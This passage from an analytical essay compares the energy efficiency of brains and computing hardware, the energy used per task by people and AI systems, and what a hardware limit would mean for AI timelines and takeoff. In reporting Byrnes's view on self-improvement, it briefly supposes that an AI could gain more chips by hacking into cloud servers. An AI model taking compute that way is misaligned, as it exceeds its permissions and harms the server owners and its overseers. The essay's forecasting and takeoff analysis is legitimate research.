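The mismatch that Byrnes describes, in which wires could work below 1 millivolt but transistors need about 500, leaves two options.

A chip could keep its transistors but carry signals at a lower voltage, raising it just before each transistor. One design uses two tiny blocks of piezoelectric material, which changes shape under a voltage and produces a voltage when squeezed. A small voltage deforms the first block, which squeezes the second, and the second produces a larger voltage. An IBM group worked on this design but seems to have abandoned it. Certain ferroelectric materials, which hold an electric polarisation, can also amplify a voltage, and researchers were still studying them in 2022. Either method would reduce energy loss in the wires, but the transistors would still switch at their full voltage.

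The other option is a switch that needs less voltage in the first place:

- A mechanical switch moves a tiny lever until two conductors touch. Thermal noise acts on the energy of the whole lever, so a lever with a charge of 1,000 electrons could switch reliably at 0.5 millivolts. Such levers may be slow, and they may stick or wear out.
- A tunnel transistor lets electrons pass through an energy barrier instead of over it. Byrnes thinks it probably works in theory.
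- A magnetic switch uses a current to flip a magnet, which changes the resistance of a connection. It is fast, but the difference between "on" and "off" is too small with known materials.

The US National Science Foundation gave a research centre working on this approach $50 million over ten years. Byrnes's doubts are about manufacturing, because a factory would have to make billions of these devices on each chip without raising the cost or the number of faulty chips.

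Lowering the voltage of ordinary transistors is easier, but it saves less energy than the formula *CV*² implies. SpiNNaker2's processors can run at 0.8 or 0.5 volts, and by that formula they should use 2.6 times less energy per operation at 0.5 volts. Scholze and colleagues measured a reduction of only 1.3 times, probably because some parts of the chip stay at 0.8 volts and because processors run more slowly at the lower voltage, so they leak current for longer during each operation.

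### What a breakthrough would do to Cannell's claim

If reversible, superconducting or millivolt devices succeeded commercially, they would refute the idea of a lasting limit near the brain's efficiency. They would succeed by doing things that neurons don't do. Frank, for example, sees no sign of anything like reversible computing in biology.

Gains from neuromorphic chips would help hardware catch up with the brain, but they wouldn't show that conventional hardware can go far beyond it. *Brain Efficiency* already names the separation of memory from computation as a major reason why GPUs use more energy than brains. If the best chips come to store weights where they use them and stay inactive most of the time, Cannell can fairly say that engineers are converging on the brain's design, as he expects.

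So far the measurements support only part of that expectation. Local memory and sparse activity look useful, but spikes do not. SpiNNaker2 is nearly a thousand times more efficient at ordinary multiplications than at simulated synaptic events. Much of the Loihi 2 language model's efficiency comes from weights with three values, an idea from machine learning. Even if hardware converged completely on the brain's design, that would show only that the design is good for slow, densely packed, irreversible hardware.

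New hardware also has to beat the conventional chips available when it arrives. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2 to 2.7 years, a device that takes ten years to reach the market will compete with chips 13 to 32 times more efficient than today's. None of the neuromorphic measurements shows a system beating a busy, modern GPU on a large language model, and the more radical devices are even further from doing so. For the next several years, the improvement of conventional chips is therefore a better guide to AI's energy use than any of these alternatives. It is a much weaker guide over several decades, because the success of even one alternative could remove the limit on which Cannell's forecast depends.

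## Energy used by people and by AI systems on the same work

Comparing energy per finished task avoids the dispute over what counts as an operation in a brain, because a person and an AI system can both write a page of text or build a spreadsheet. A brain running at 20 watts uses 1 watt-hour (Wh) every three minutes.

### Prompts and agent tasks

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the electricity Google used to answer text prompts to its Gemini assistant in May 2025. The median prompt took 0.24 Wh, which would run a brain for 43 seconds. AI chips used 58% of that electricity and their host computers 25%. Idle machines, kept ready for peaks in demand, used 10%, and cooling and other overheads used 8%. Counting only active chips in the most efficient data centres gives 0.10 Wh, or 18 seconds.

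The average prompt may take more energy than the median one, because a small share of prompts use a disproportionate amount. Elsworth and colleagues also report that the median prompt took 33 times as much energy a year earlier, which would be about 8 Wh, or what the brain uses in 24 minutes. Better models account for a factor of 23 in this reduction, so most of the gain came from doing less computation per prompt.

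Harder requests take much more energy. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to include servers and cooling. The table gives his reference values. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and an agent calls a model many times and uses tools.

| Task | Energy | Range | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 Wh | 1 minute |
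| Reasoning answer | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 Wh | 14 minutes |
| One task given to an agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 Wh | 7.5 hours |
| One session with a coding agent | 321 Wh | 41–1,200 Wh | 16 hours |
| A developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200–5,900 Wh | 4.5 days |

The value for reasoning relies mostly on one modelling study. Bahi considers the agent values the least certain because they come from two people's usage logs. They also depend on how much energy an agent uses to reread text, and no provider discloses that figure.

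A developer's brain uses 160 Wh in an eight-hour day, so by these estimates the agents use about 13 times as much. To tell which is more efficient, we would also need to know how much work the agents finished.

### Writing and illustration

In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared the carbon emissions of people and AI systems. They assumed that an author writes 300 words an hour, a rate based on Mark Twain's output, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. An American's total emissions average about 1,700 grams of carbon dioxide an hour, or 1,400 grams for the page. An Indian author's emissions for the page are 180 grams.

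They estimated that a ChatGPT query emits 2.2 grams. Most of this is the query's share of the emissions from training GPT-3. They assumed that OpenAI retrained the model every month and served 10 million queries a day. They concluded that ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less per page than an American and 130 times less than an Indian. Dividing the American's 1,400 grams per page by 2.2 gives only about 640, so they seem to have assumed that a query produces more than a page.

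The estimate of 3.2 hours per illustration comes from dividing an average price of $200 by an hourly rate of $62.50. The AI systems' emissions per image were 310 to 2,900 times lower than a person's.

These ratios are so large because Tomlinson and colleagues attribute the person's whole footprint to the task, including heating and travel. They state this assumption, but it makes the ratios a poor guide to the emissions AI saves, because the writer's home still needs heating when ChatGPT writes the page. The ratios also leave out the emissions of the person using the AI. By the paper's figures, an American who spends a minute writing a prompt and a few seconds waiting emits 30 grams. Adding this to ChatGPT's 2.2 grams lowers the ratio from 640 to about 40.

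Comparing only the brain with the AI system changes the result even more. At the carbon intensity of GPT-3's training, the AI system's 2.2 grams of CO2e correspond to about 5 Wh. The writer's brain uses 17 Wh in 50 minutes, about three times as much. For an image, the illustrator's brain uses 64 Wh, while the image generator Midjourney uses at most about 4.5 Wh.

AI's advantage in writing has grown since then. A short chat answer, often about a page long, now uses around 0.34 Wh, about 50 times less than the author's brain uses to write a page. If the text is good enough to use, AI already needs less energy for this work, even when only the person's brain is counted. The minute spent on the prompt uses another 0.33 Wh of brain energy, about as much as the answer.

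Later comparisons still count more than the energy a person's body uses. *MADP* (2026), which compares ways of processing invoices, counts commuting and 10 square metres of heated office for each worker. The office alone uses 1,600 kilowatt-hours a year, or about 910 watts during eight-hour working days. An AI query uses 0.75 watt-hours including overheads, which equals three seconds of that office's energy use but more than two minutes of a brain's. Melbourne Business School's *AI agents are scaling fast and so is their energy footprint* cites the 2024 study as evidence that generative AI is more efficient than a human. The study's headline ratios can't show this, because they mostly reflect how people live.

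### Professional tasks

A better comparison uses recorded working times and checks the quality of the results. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five openly available models on 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing accounts or planning factory schedules. Experts had already done the same tasks without AI and recorded their hours. Another AI model compared each pair of results without knowing which was the expert's. The researchers counted time as saved only if the AI system's work won or tied, but they included the energy used in its failed attempts.

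The most capable of the five, GLM 5.2, used 0.430 megajoules (119 Wh) per task and saved an average of 1.64 hours. That is

119 Wh ÷ 1.64 hours = 73 Wh per hour saved,

or 3.6 times what a brain uses in an hour. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, succeeded less often but saved 2.8 times as many hours per joule. It therefore used about 26 Wh per hour saved, only 1.3 times as much as a brain. Both figures are slightly too high as measures of energy per hour of expert work, because Zeinali and colleagues subtract the AI's running time from the hours saved. Without that subtraction, they could be as low as 59 and 23 Wh.

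Other choices favour the AI. The measurements leave out cooling and the time someone would need to check the work. The AI judge agreed with human experts on only 23 of 32 comparisons. Many experts now use AI, which makes them faster and their work harder to match. Against those experts, GLM 5.2 saved 65% less time per joule, so each hour saved took about 208 Wh, ten times the energy a brain uses in an hour.

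Failed attempts matter when comparing the energy that people and AI systems use on the same work. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), the model Mistral Small 24B finished every task but succeeded at only 76% of them, so its energy per finished task was about a quarter lower than its energy per success.

Cannell's figure for running a brain-sized network on a GPU is one kilowatt, or 1,000 Wh per hour of work. GLM 5.2 and Gemma both come much closer to the brain's energy use. Gemma needs far less than Cannell's figure partly because it has 31 billion weights, thousands of times fewer than the brain has synapses. AI systems can therefore approach the brain's energy use on a task without hardware as efficient as the brain, if a much smaller network can do the task.

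### Open problems in mathematics

On the hardest problems, AI systems can succeed where people have failed, but they use a great deal of energy. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four solved none.

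Adamczewski and Bloom report costs but not energy, so estimating energy requires assuming a ratio of energy to dollars. One such ratio comes from *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), in which the programmer Simon Couch studied his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He estimated that he used 1,300 Wh on a typical day, at a price of $15–20, according to a passage quoted in *I’m Not Sweating My AI Energy Usage* (2026). The table compares his ratio with two from the professional tasks and with the cost of hardware and electricity alone at Stargate, about $1.40 per kilowatt-hour used.

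| Basis for the estimate | Wh per dollar | Energy for $300 | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, professional tasks | 19 | 6 kWh | 290 hours |
| GLM 5.2, professional tasks | 62 | 19 kWh | 930 hours |
| Couch's coding agent | 65–87 | 20–26 kWh | 980–1,300 hours |
| Stargate hardware and electricity only | about 700 | 210 kWh | 10,500 hours |

The last row is close to an upper limit, since OpenAI's prices also cover research, staff and idle machines. Couch's ratio is probably the most relevant because it describes a commercial agent at commercial prices. It gives 14 to 21 kilowatt-hours for each of the two solutions, as much energy as a brain uses in 700 to 1,100 hours, or roughly four to six months of full-time work. It also implies an average draw of about a kilowatt, which is plausible for one AI chip and its share of a server.

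Failed attempts raise the energy per solution. Because the assumed prices were wrong, Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545–572 each. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that with a strict $300 limit, the expected cost of a solution would be roughly $10,000, or 650 to 870 kilowatt-hours by Couch's ratio. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five solved problems for over $220,000. That is at least $44,000 per solution, or roughly 2.9 to 3.8 megawatt-hours.

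No comparable figure exists for people. Erdős posed one of the five problems in 1931, and nobody knows how many hours mathematicians have spent on it since. A person who solved one in a month would probably have used less energy than Astra, especially since a person would not normally have to write the proof in Lean. But no one had solved them, so a system can surpass people at valuable work even if it uses far more energy than a brain would.

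### The energy of learning

People and AI systems also use energy to learn. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, according to Tomlinson and colleagues. That equals the energy 367 such brains use in 20 years. Training BLOOM, a model of similar size, took 433 megawatt-hours, which equals the energy 123 brains use over the same period.

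Both models are old and small by today's standards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that most developers don't disclose the energy use of their production models. A hypothetical training run that drew 100 megawatts for three months would use 219,000 megawatt-hours, as much as 62,000 brains use in their first 20 years.

Training energy looks much smaller when it is divided among all of a model's uses. OpenAI reported a billion ChatGPT messages a day in December 2024. If that rate held for a year, the 100-megawatt run would add 0.6 Wh to each message, which is less than a brain uses in two minutes. GPT-3's training would add only 0.0035 Wh, compared with 4.3 Wh assuming monthly retraining and 10 million queries a day.

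Only one worker benefits from a person's learning. Spread over a career of 80,000 hours, the 3.5 megawatt-hours used for that learning add 44 Wh to each hour of work, which is more than the brain uses during that hour.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar comparison in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, when an interviewer asked about the energy needed to train AI models. He said "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", and mentioned 20 years of life and the food a person eats. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

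Altman is right that a fair comparison of efficiency should include the energy that both people and AI systems use to learn. His point is much weaker as a defence of AI's electricity use. Parents don't raise children in order to produce workers, and children need food whether or not OpenAI trains another model. The energy for training therefore adds to what people already use.

### How the boundary changes the answer

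The table compares GLM 5.2's 73 Wh per hour saved with the energy of an hour of human work, counted in six ways. The last row converts an American's emissions into electricity at the carbon intensity of GPT-3's training.

| What counts for the person | Energy per hour | GLM 5.2 in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Extra brain energy for a demanding task | 1 Wh | 73 times as much |
| Whole brain | 20 Wh | 3.6 times as much |
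| Whole brain, plus a share of its first 20 years | 64 Wh | 1.1 times as much |
| Resting body | 100 Wh | 27% less |
| Office space | 910 Wh | 12 times less |
| An American's whole footprint | about 4,000 Wh | 55 times less |

The estimate of the AI's energy use also depends on what is counted. Adding 13% for cooling and other overheads, the typical figure Bahi uses, would raise GLM 5.2's energy to 82 Wh. Including a share of the training energy would raise it further, by an unknown amount. None of the per-task estimates Bahi collected includes the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

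Which energy to count depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether AI reduces emissions should count only the energy use that changes when AI takes over a task, such as the electricity a laptop no longer uses. An employer who closes an office can also count the building's energy. For Cannell's question about how well brains and machines turn energy into thought, the fairest comparison is between the whole brain and the whole computer system, including its memory and cooling. There is also a case for counting the body's other organs, since they keep the brain alive much as cooling keeps a data centre running. On the professional tasks, GLM 5.2 uses more energy than a person's brain but less than their whole body.

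## What a hardware limit would mean for timelines and takeoff

Cannell expects AI to reach human level only towards the end of Moore's law and then to improve slowly, because chips will have little room left to become more efficient. He contrasts this with a world in which chips could still become a million times more efficient than the brain.

### How long a millionfold gain would take

Cannell's figure of two decades for a millionfold gain assumes one doubling a year, which is faster than any measured trend in energy efficiency. The table shows how long the measured trends would take to produce a millionfold gain and a 94-fold gain. Chips could become at most 94 times as energy-efficient as the brain if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the chip limit is right.

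| Time per doubling | Basis | Factor of 1,000,000 | Factor of 94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Cannell's assumption | 20 years | 7 years |
| 1.5 years | Computers, 1946–2000 | 30 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | AI chips | 40 years | 13 years |
| 2.7 years | Processors since 2000 | 54 years | 18 years |
| About 6 years | H100 to Rubin, at 16 bits | 120 years | 39 years |

On these central estimates, the real world lies between Cannell's two, with about two orders of magnitude left for chips beyond the brain.

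For better chips to drive a fast takeoff, AI would have to compress most of this time into months. A millionfold gain in one year would mean progress 40 to 54 times faster than the recent trends. Factories would also have to make the new chips, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that manufacturers need about a year to produce as many AI chips as already exist. A large gap between the brain's efficiency and the hardware limit is therefore not enough for a fast takeoff, and a small gap prevents one only if AI has no quicker way to improve than through better chips.

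### Why an efficient brain can mean earlier AI

Cannell's premise can also support short timelines. Because the brain's power is known, a minimum energy per operation sets a maximum on how much the brain can compute. By his estimate, an 8-bit analog multiplication takes at least 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so a 10-watt brain can do at most

10 W ÷ 10⁻¹⁵ J = 10¹⁶ multiplications a second.

His own estimate is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, which a single GPU already matched in 2021. He can therefore expect human-level AI soon and still doubt that a fast takeoff will follow. The maximum depends on the assumed precision, though. At 4 bits, each multiplication would need 1/256 as much energy, so the brain could do 256 times as many.

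Sceptics about near-term AI put the brain's computation much higher. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. The next table uses the paper's assumptions that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second and rents for $2.50 an hour at scale.

| Brain's FLOP per second | H100s needed to match it | Cost per hour | Best conventional chip at 4 bits, compared with the brain |
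|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 2.5 cents | 9,400 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.50 | 94 times as efficient |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $250 | about equal |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 100,000 to 1 million | $250,000 to $2.5 million | 1,000 to 10,000 times less efficient |

The less the brain computes, the sooner AI can affordably match it and the further chips can surpass it afterwards. Cannell's physical argument implies shorter timelines because it rules out the last row.

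### How Cannell's predictions have fared

The boldest prediction in *Brain Efficiency*, from early 2022, is that if engineers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model as a population of about 1,000 agents. Cannell estimated that this would take about 1,000 GPUs, a month or less and $1 million. At the megawatt he assumes, a month's run would use about 730 megawatt-hours, little more than half the energy used to train GPT-3. Nobody has trained a system with the full range of human abilities that cheaply, but this doesn't refute his prediction, because developers may lack the methods he had in mind.

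Cannell also predicted that the world's GPUs would outperform the world's brains in about a decade, with the GPUs' total output roughly doubling every year. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would total 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could do about 4 × 10²², or 1/200 as much. If that capacity doubles every year, it will match the brains in 2033, about a year later than he predicted. The comparison is rough because Cannell counted consumer GPUs, while Epoch AI's figure covers only AI chips.

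His forecast for energy efficiency is harder to judge. He thought physics allowed GPUs another one or two orders of magnitude of improvement, but he expected less than one in practice. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures, an H100 system does 1.8 times as many 16-bit FLOP per joule as its 2020 predecessor, the A100. The Rubin improves on the H100 by another factor of 1.6, for a total of 2.9. But the Rubin does about 25 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the A100 did at 16 bits. So for work that tolerates 4-bit precision, chips have already passed the tenfold gain he expected them to stay below, though they are still well short of it for work that needs 16 bits.

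In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need "GPT4 -ish levels of training compute" and superintelligence far more. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cannell estimates that a brain uses 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 years, so he expected machines to learn at nearly human efficiency. Developers have since trained models with much more computation than GPT-4. Some of these do professional work and have proved open conjectures, but people still disagree about whether any is AGI. Cannell gave no test for AGI, but if it means the ability to do nearly everything people can, his figure was probably too low.

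### Algorithms first, efficient hardware later

In the discussion beneath *Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes questioned the order of events in Cannell's model. As he read it, the model starts with hardware as efficient as the brain, and AI then improves itself only if Moore's law can still continue.

Byrnes expects the algorithms to come first. They could match the brain in some respects while running on banks of GPUs that draw hundreds of kilowatts, because developers are happy to pay for the power. After that, AI could improve in three ways:

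- Programmers, or the AI itself, could write better code.
- The AI could train for longer or on better material.
- It could run on more chips, because its developers buy them after promising results or because it hacks into cloud servers.

He left out better chips because he thinks of a hard takeoff as lasting months at most, and chipmaking is slower than that. Another commenter replied that an AI with advanced nanotechnology could make new chips quickly, but accepted that such an AI would already have to be very capable.

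Events so far fit the first half of this order. GLM 5.2 does many hours of expert work while using 3.6 times the energy of a brain, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős problems using as much energy as a brain uses in months of full-time work. Neither needed hardware as efficient as a brain. The second half is harder to test because it describes what happens once AI matches people across most kinds of work.

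Cannell accepted much of this and noted that a human worker costs four or five orders of magnitude more than the energy the worker uses.

Cannell was less willing to accept that much better algorithms remain to be found, since evolution has come close to the best solution on so many other measures. Byrnes thought evolution could have missed algorithms that need long sequences of steps, because neurons are too slow to run them. Cannell replied that fetching data from a distance takes so much energy that parallel machines with local memory usually do better.

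Byrnes answered that he was thinking mainly of delay, and gave the example of a program that calculates sines. With only two clock cycles, the program must look up the answer in a giant table. With ten, it can first reduce the angle to a standard range and use a smaller table. With 200, it needs almost no memory. A fast machine could likewise replace memory with calculation, using methods that may never have arisen in evolution. Cannell's point about energy is persuasive for vision, but neither he nor Byrnes had evidence about reasoning or planning.

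### Forecasts built on the brain's FLOP count

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used an estimate of the brain's computation to forecast when transformative AI might arrive. She assumed about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing once a second at one FLOP per firing, which gives 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and raised this to 10¹⁶ to leave a margin. From this she estimated that training such a system would take between about 10²⁴ FLOP, if a machine could learn as efficiently as a person does in a lifetime, and about 10⁵⁰ FLOP, if developers had to repeat the whole of evolution.

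Cotra then asked when a developer could afford each amount, given trends in the price of computation, budgets and algorithms. A limit on chips would affect such a forecast by keeping the price of computation from falling further. But the estimates span 26 orders of magnitude, so gaining or losing two orders of magnitude from hardware changes the date only if the true requirement is just beyond what developers could otherwise afford. GPT-4 had already exceeded the lowest estimate by 2023.

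Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use a similar starting point to argue that transformative AGI is very unlikely by 2043. They define it as AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, robots included, and that companies have already deployed at scale. They list ten conditions and estimate the chance of each if the earlier ones hold:

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
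| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% |
| Industry greatly expands chip and power production | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself does not derail it | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

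The product is 0.4%.

The 16% estimate depends on how much computation AGI needs and how much cheaper computation becomes. The paper spreads probability evenly over ten orders of magnitude for the computation needed, from less than a ten-thousandth of its estimate for the brain to more than ten thousand times that estimate. It gives a 50% chance that computation becomes about ten times cheaper and a 40% chance that it becomes about a hundred times cheaper. The 16% is the total probability of the combinations in which AGI costs less than $25 an hour.

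They doubt that hardware will become efficient enough to make AGI affordable by 2043. At their upper estimate for the brain, one AGI on H100s would need about a gigawatt, and 100 million such AGIs would use about as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. They give a new kind of computing device about a 0.3% chance of arriving by 2043. Of six major transistor improvements they examined, the quickest took about 12 years to go from prototype to mass production and the slowest about 40. If affordable AGI does exist by 2043, they are more than 99% sure it will be because it needs far less computation than they estimate the brain does, so their forecast depends on software at least as much as on chips.

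The 46% is the estimated probability of producing enough chips and power. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" estimates that for AGI to do a tenth of the world's work, industry would need 300,000 to 30 million wafers of chips a hundred times better than the H100, and 30 to 3,000 gigawatt-scale power plants. Training could need between 20,000 and a billion wafers.

### Objections to the 0.4%

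The brain estimate is the weakest part of the hardware case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply Cotra's figures by 1,000 because artificial networks need many units to imitate one neuron, and by another 100 because a neuron keeps computing when it isn't firing. The factor of 1,000 relies on Beniaguev and colleagues, who measured how hard a neuron is to predict. That difficulty can far exceed what the neuron contributes to thought.

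The upper estimate also fits badly with the brain's energy use. At 10²¹ FLOP per second, even an ideal irreversible computer that erases eight bits per operation would need about 24 watts at body temperature, more than the brain's 20. Cannell and these sceptics both describe the brain as very efficient, but the sceptics' estimate implies that it is several orders of magnitude more efficient than Cannell's does.

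Lowering their brain estimate by five orders of magnitude, to between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶, while keeping their other assumptions raises the 16% to about 66%. The total would then be 1.6%.

The calculation also leaves out several combinations that cost exactly the threshold of $25 an hour. Including them would raise the 16% to about 25%.

Multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, as they acknowledge. They say they avoided the two usual mistakes, ignoring alternative routes and forgetting that success at one step makes others more likely. The second mistake is hard to avoid. For example, AGI that learned quickly and ran cheaply would attract huge investment in chips, so 46% may be too low if the first three conditions hold.

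Even if both hardware steps were certain, their other eight steps would leave only a 5.4% chance, so a reader who completely rejects their hardware argument can still share most of their doubt about 2043.

### The hardware steps in 2026

Cost is no longer an obstacle for the work AI can already do. GLM 5.2 used 73 watt-hours per hour of expert time saved, at 62 watt-hours per dollar, so each hour saved cost about $1.20. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a higher standard, AI that does nearly all work, and the remaining tasks may take much more computation. Solving one of the Erdős problems cost thousands of dollars, including failed attempts. Still, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate that human-level work would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars an hour on 2023 hardware looks far too high for a growing share of office jobs.

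Chip production has also grown quickly. In early 2023 they estimated that NVIDIA made the equivalent of about a million A100s a year. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, or about 65 million A100s. By their lowest estimate, doing a tenth of the world's work without any better chips would take about two billion H100s. If the stock doubled every year, it would reach that number in 2032.

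Power is the harder part of that step. By their figures, two billion H100s would need around 3,000 gigawatts, about six times what American power plants generate. Chips ten times as energy-efficient could do the same work with around 300 gigawatts.

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for his work on low-precision computing, made a newer argument from hardware limits in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He argues that GPUs stopped improving much in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from features such as lower precision, which engineers can add only once. Since steady progress in AI takes exponentially more computation, he expects scaling to run out soon.

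Dan Fu, who works on making AI programs run faster on GPUs, replied that today's systems use only part of what their chips can do. He added that current models reflect hardware from a year or more ago, because training and release take time. They do not yet show the effect of larger clusters of newer chips.

The chip figures support Dettmers on precision, since efficiency at 16 bits rose only 1.6 times from the H100 to the Rubin. Fu's first point is sound, but better use of chips is also a one-time gain, because a training run at half of peak speed can at most double its speed. Neither argument is much evidence of how far better algorithms could go.

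### Software, better chips and more chips

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could speed up its own development. It could write better AI software, design better chips, or build more chips with the help of robots. They measure each in effective compute, the computation it would take to get the same result with today's algorithms.

| Source of growth | Room before physical limits | Main delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating by itself |
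|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 orders of magnitude | months, to train a new model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 2 in the current paradigm, about 6 near the Landauer limit | many months, to make new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | about 5 on Earth, plus 9 with all the Sun's energy | years, to build factories | about 80% |

The estimates are very rough, and the probabilities ignore obstacles such as regulation. The two orders of magnitude of improvement left for conventional chips match Ho and colleagues' estimate, and are a small part of the total. In recent years, an advance like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken three orders of magnitude of effective compute, so two would produce about two-thirds of such an advance.

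The software figure has two parts. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI as good as top human experts takes 10²⁹ FLOP to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore gain five orders of magnitude. They guess that software could gain another seven by surpassing the brain's efficiency. Cannell would dispute those seven, since he thinks the brain already learns about as efficiently as a machine can. Without them, software and chip production would still offer ten orders of magnitude together, compared with two from better conventional chips.

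Whether software alone could produce a fast takeoff depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of the research effort so far doubles software efficiency *r* times, and that AI does all the research. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The central estimate that Davidson and colleagues give is *r* = 1.2, so each doubling would take 11% less time than the last. All the later ones together would take about eight times as long as the first. If the first took a month, software could reach its limits within a year. But their range for *r* runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and at 0.4 each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last. This calculation also assumes that researchers don't need more chips to test their ideas.

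Davidson and colleagues now consider a takeoff within days very unlikely, because training a new model takes about three months. They find it plausible that a burst of software progress could slow after about three orders of magnitude. Further growth would then have to wait for more chips and factories, which is the case where Cannell's argument matters most.

### If efficiency stopped at 100 times today's level

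Little of AI's recent progress has come from gains in chips' energy efficiency. Davidson and colleagues report that training computation has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year and that better algorithms have added a factor of 3, for a combined factor of about 12.6. Chips have become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, which accounts for about 13% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 3 in training computation must have come from more chips, more power and longer runs.

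Now suppose that efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year until it reaches 100 times today's level, after almost 14 years, and then stops for good. Suppose also that software keeps improving threefold a year, and that the power for one training run triples each year from 1 gigawatt until it reaches 100 gigawatts. That is about a fifth of what American power plants generate, and at Stargate's cost per kilowatt, the equipment would cost $5.7 trillion.

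| Growth from today | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip efficiency | 5 times | 29 times | 100 times |
| Power | 100 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| Software | 240 times | 59,000 times | 3.5 × 10⁹ times |
| Effective compute | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Effective compute if efficiency never stopped | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Effective compute if software improved only 1.5 times a year | 4,100 | 1.7 × 10⁵ | 3.3 × 10⁷ |

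The efficiency limit makes no difference for the first 13 years and reduces the result by a factor of eight after 20 years. Slower software progress reduces it by a factor of about a million over the same period. Power could not triple every year for long, since the American grid is growing by only a few gigawatts a year. But the last column would be the same if power took 20 years to reach 100 gigawatts.

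The pace of software progress is therefore the assumption that matters most, and it is uncertain. Google cut the energy of a median Gemini prompt 23-fold in a year through better models, much more than the usual factor of 3, but that figure covers only one product. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) re-examines an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It finds that improvements that help at any scale explained less than a factor of 100. Most of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the amount of computation, above all the switch to the transformer design. If future improvements work the same way, software progress will slow when computation stops growing, and a limit on chips will slow AI progress more than the table suggests.

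A limit on efficiency would matter much more if software stalled early. If software contributed only three orders of magnitude, and chips and power two each, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10⁷ and then stop. If chips could instead become a million times more efficient, effective compute would grow by a factor of 10¹¹. Those four extra orders of magnitude would be worth more than another advance the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.
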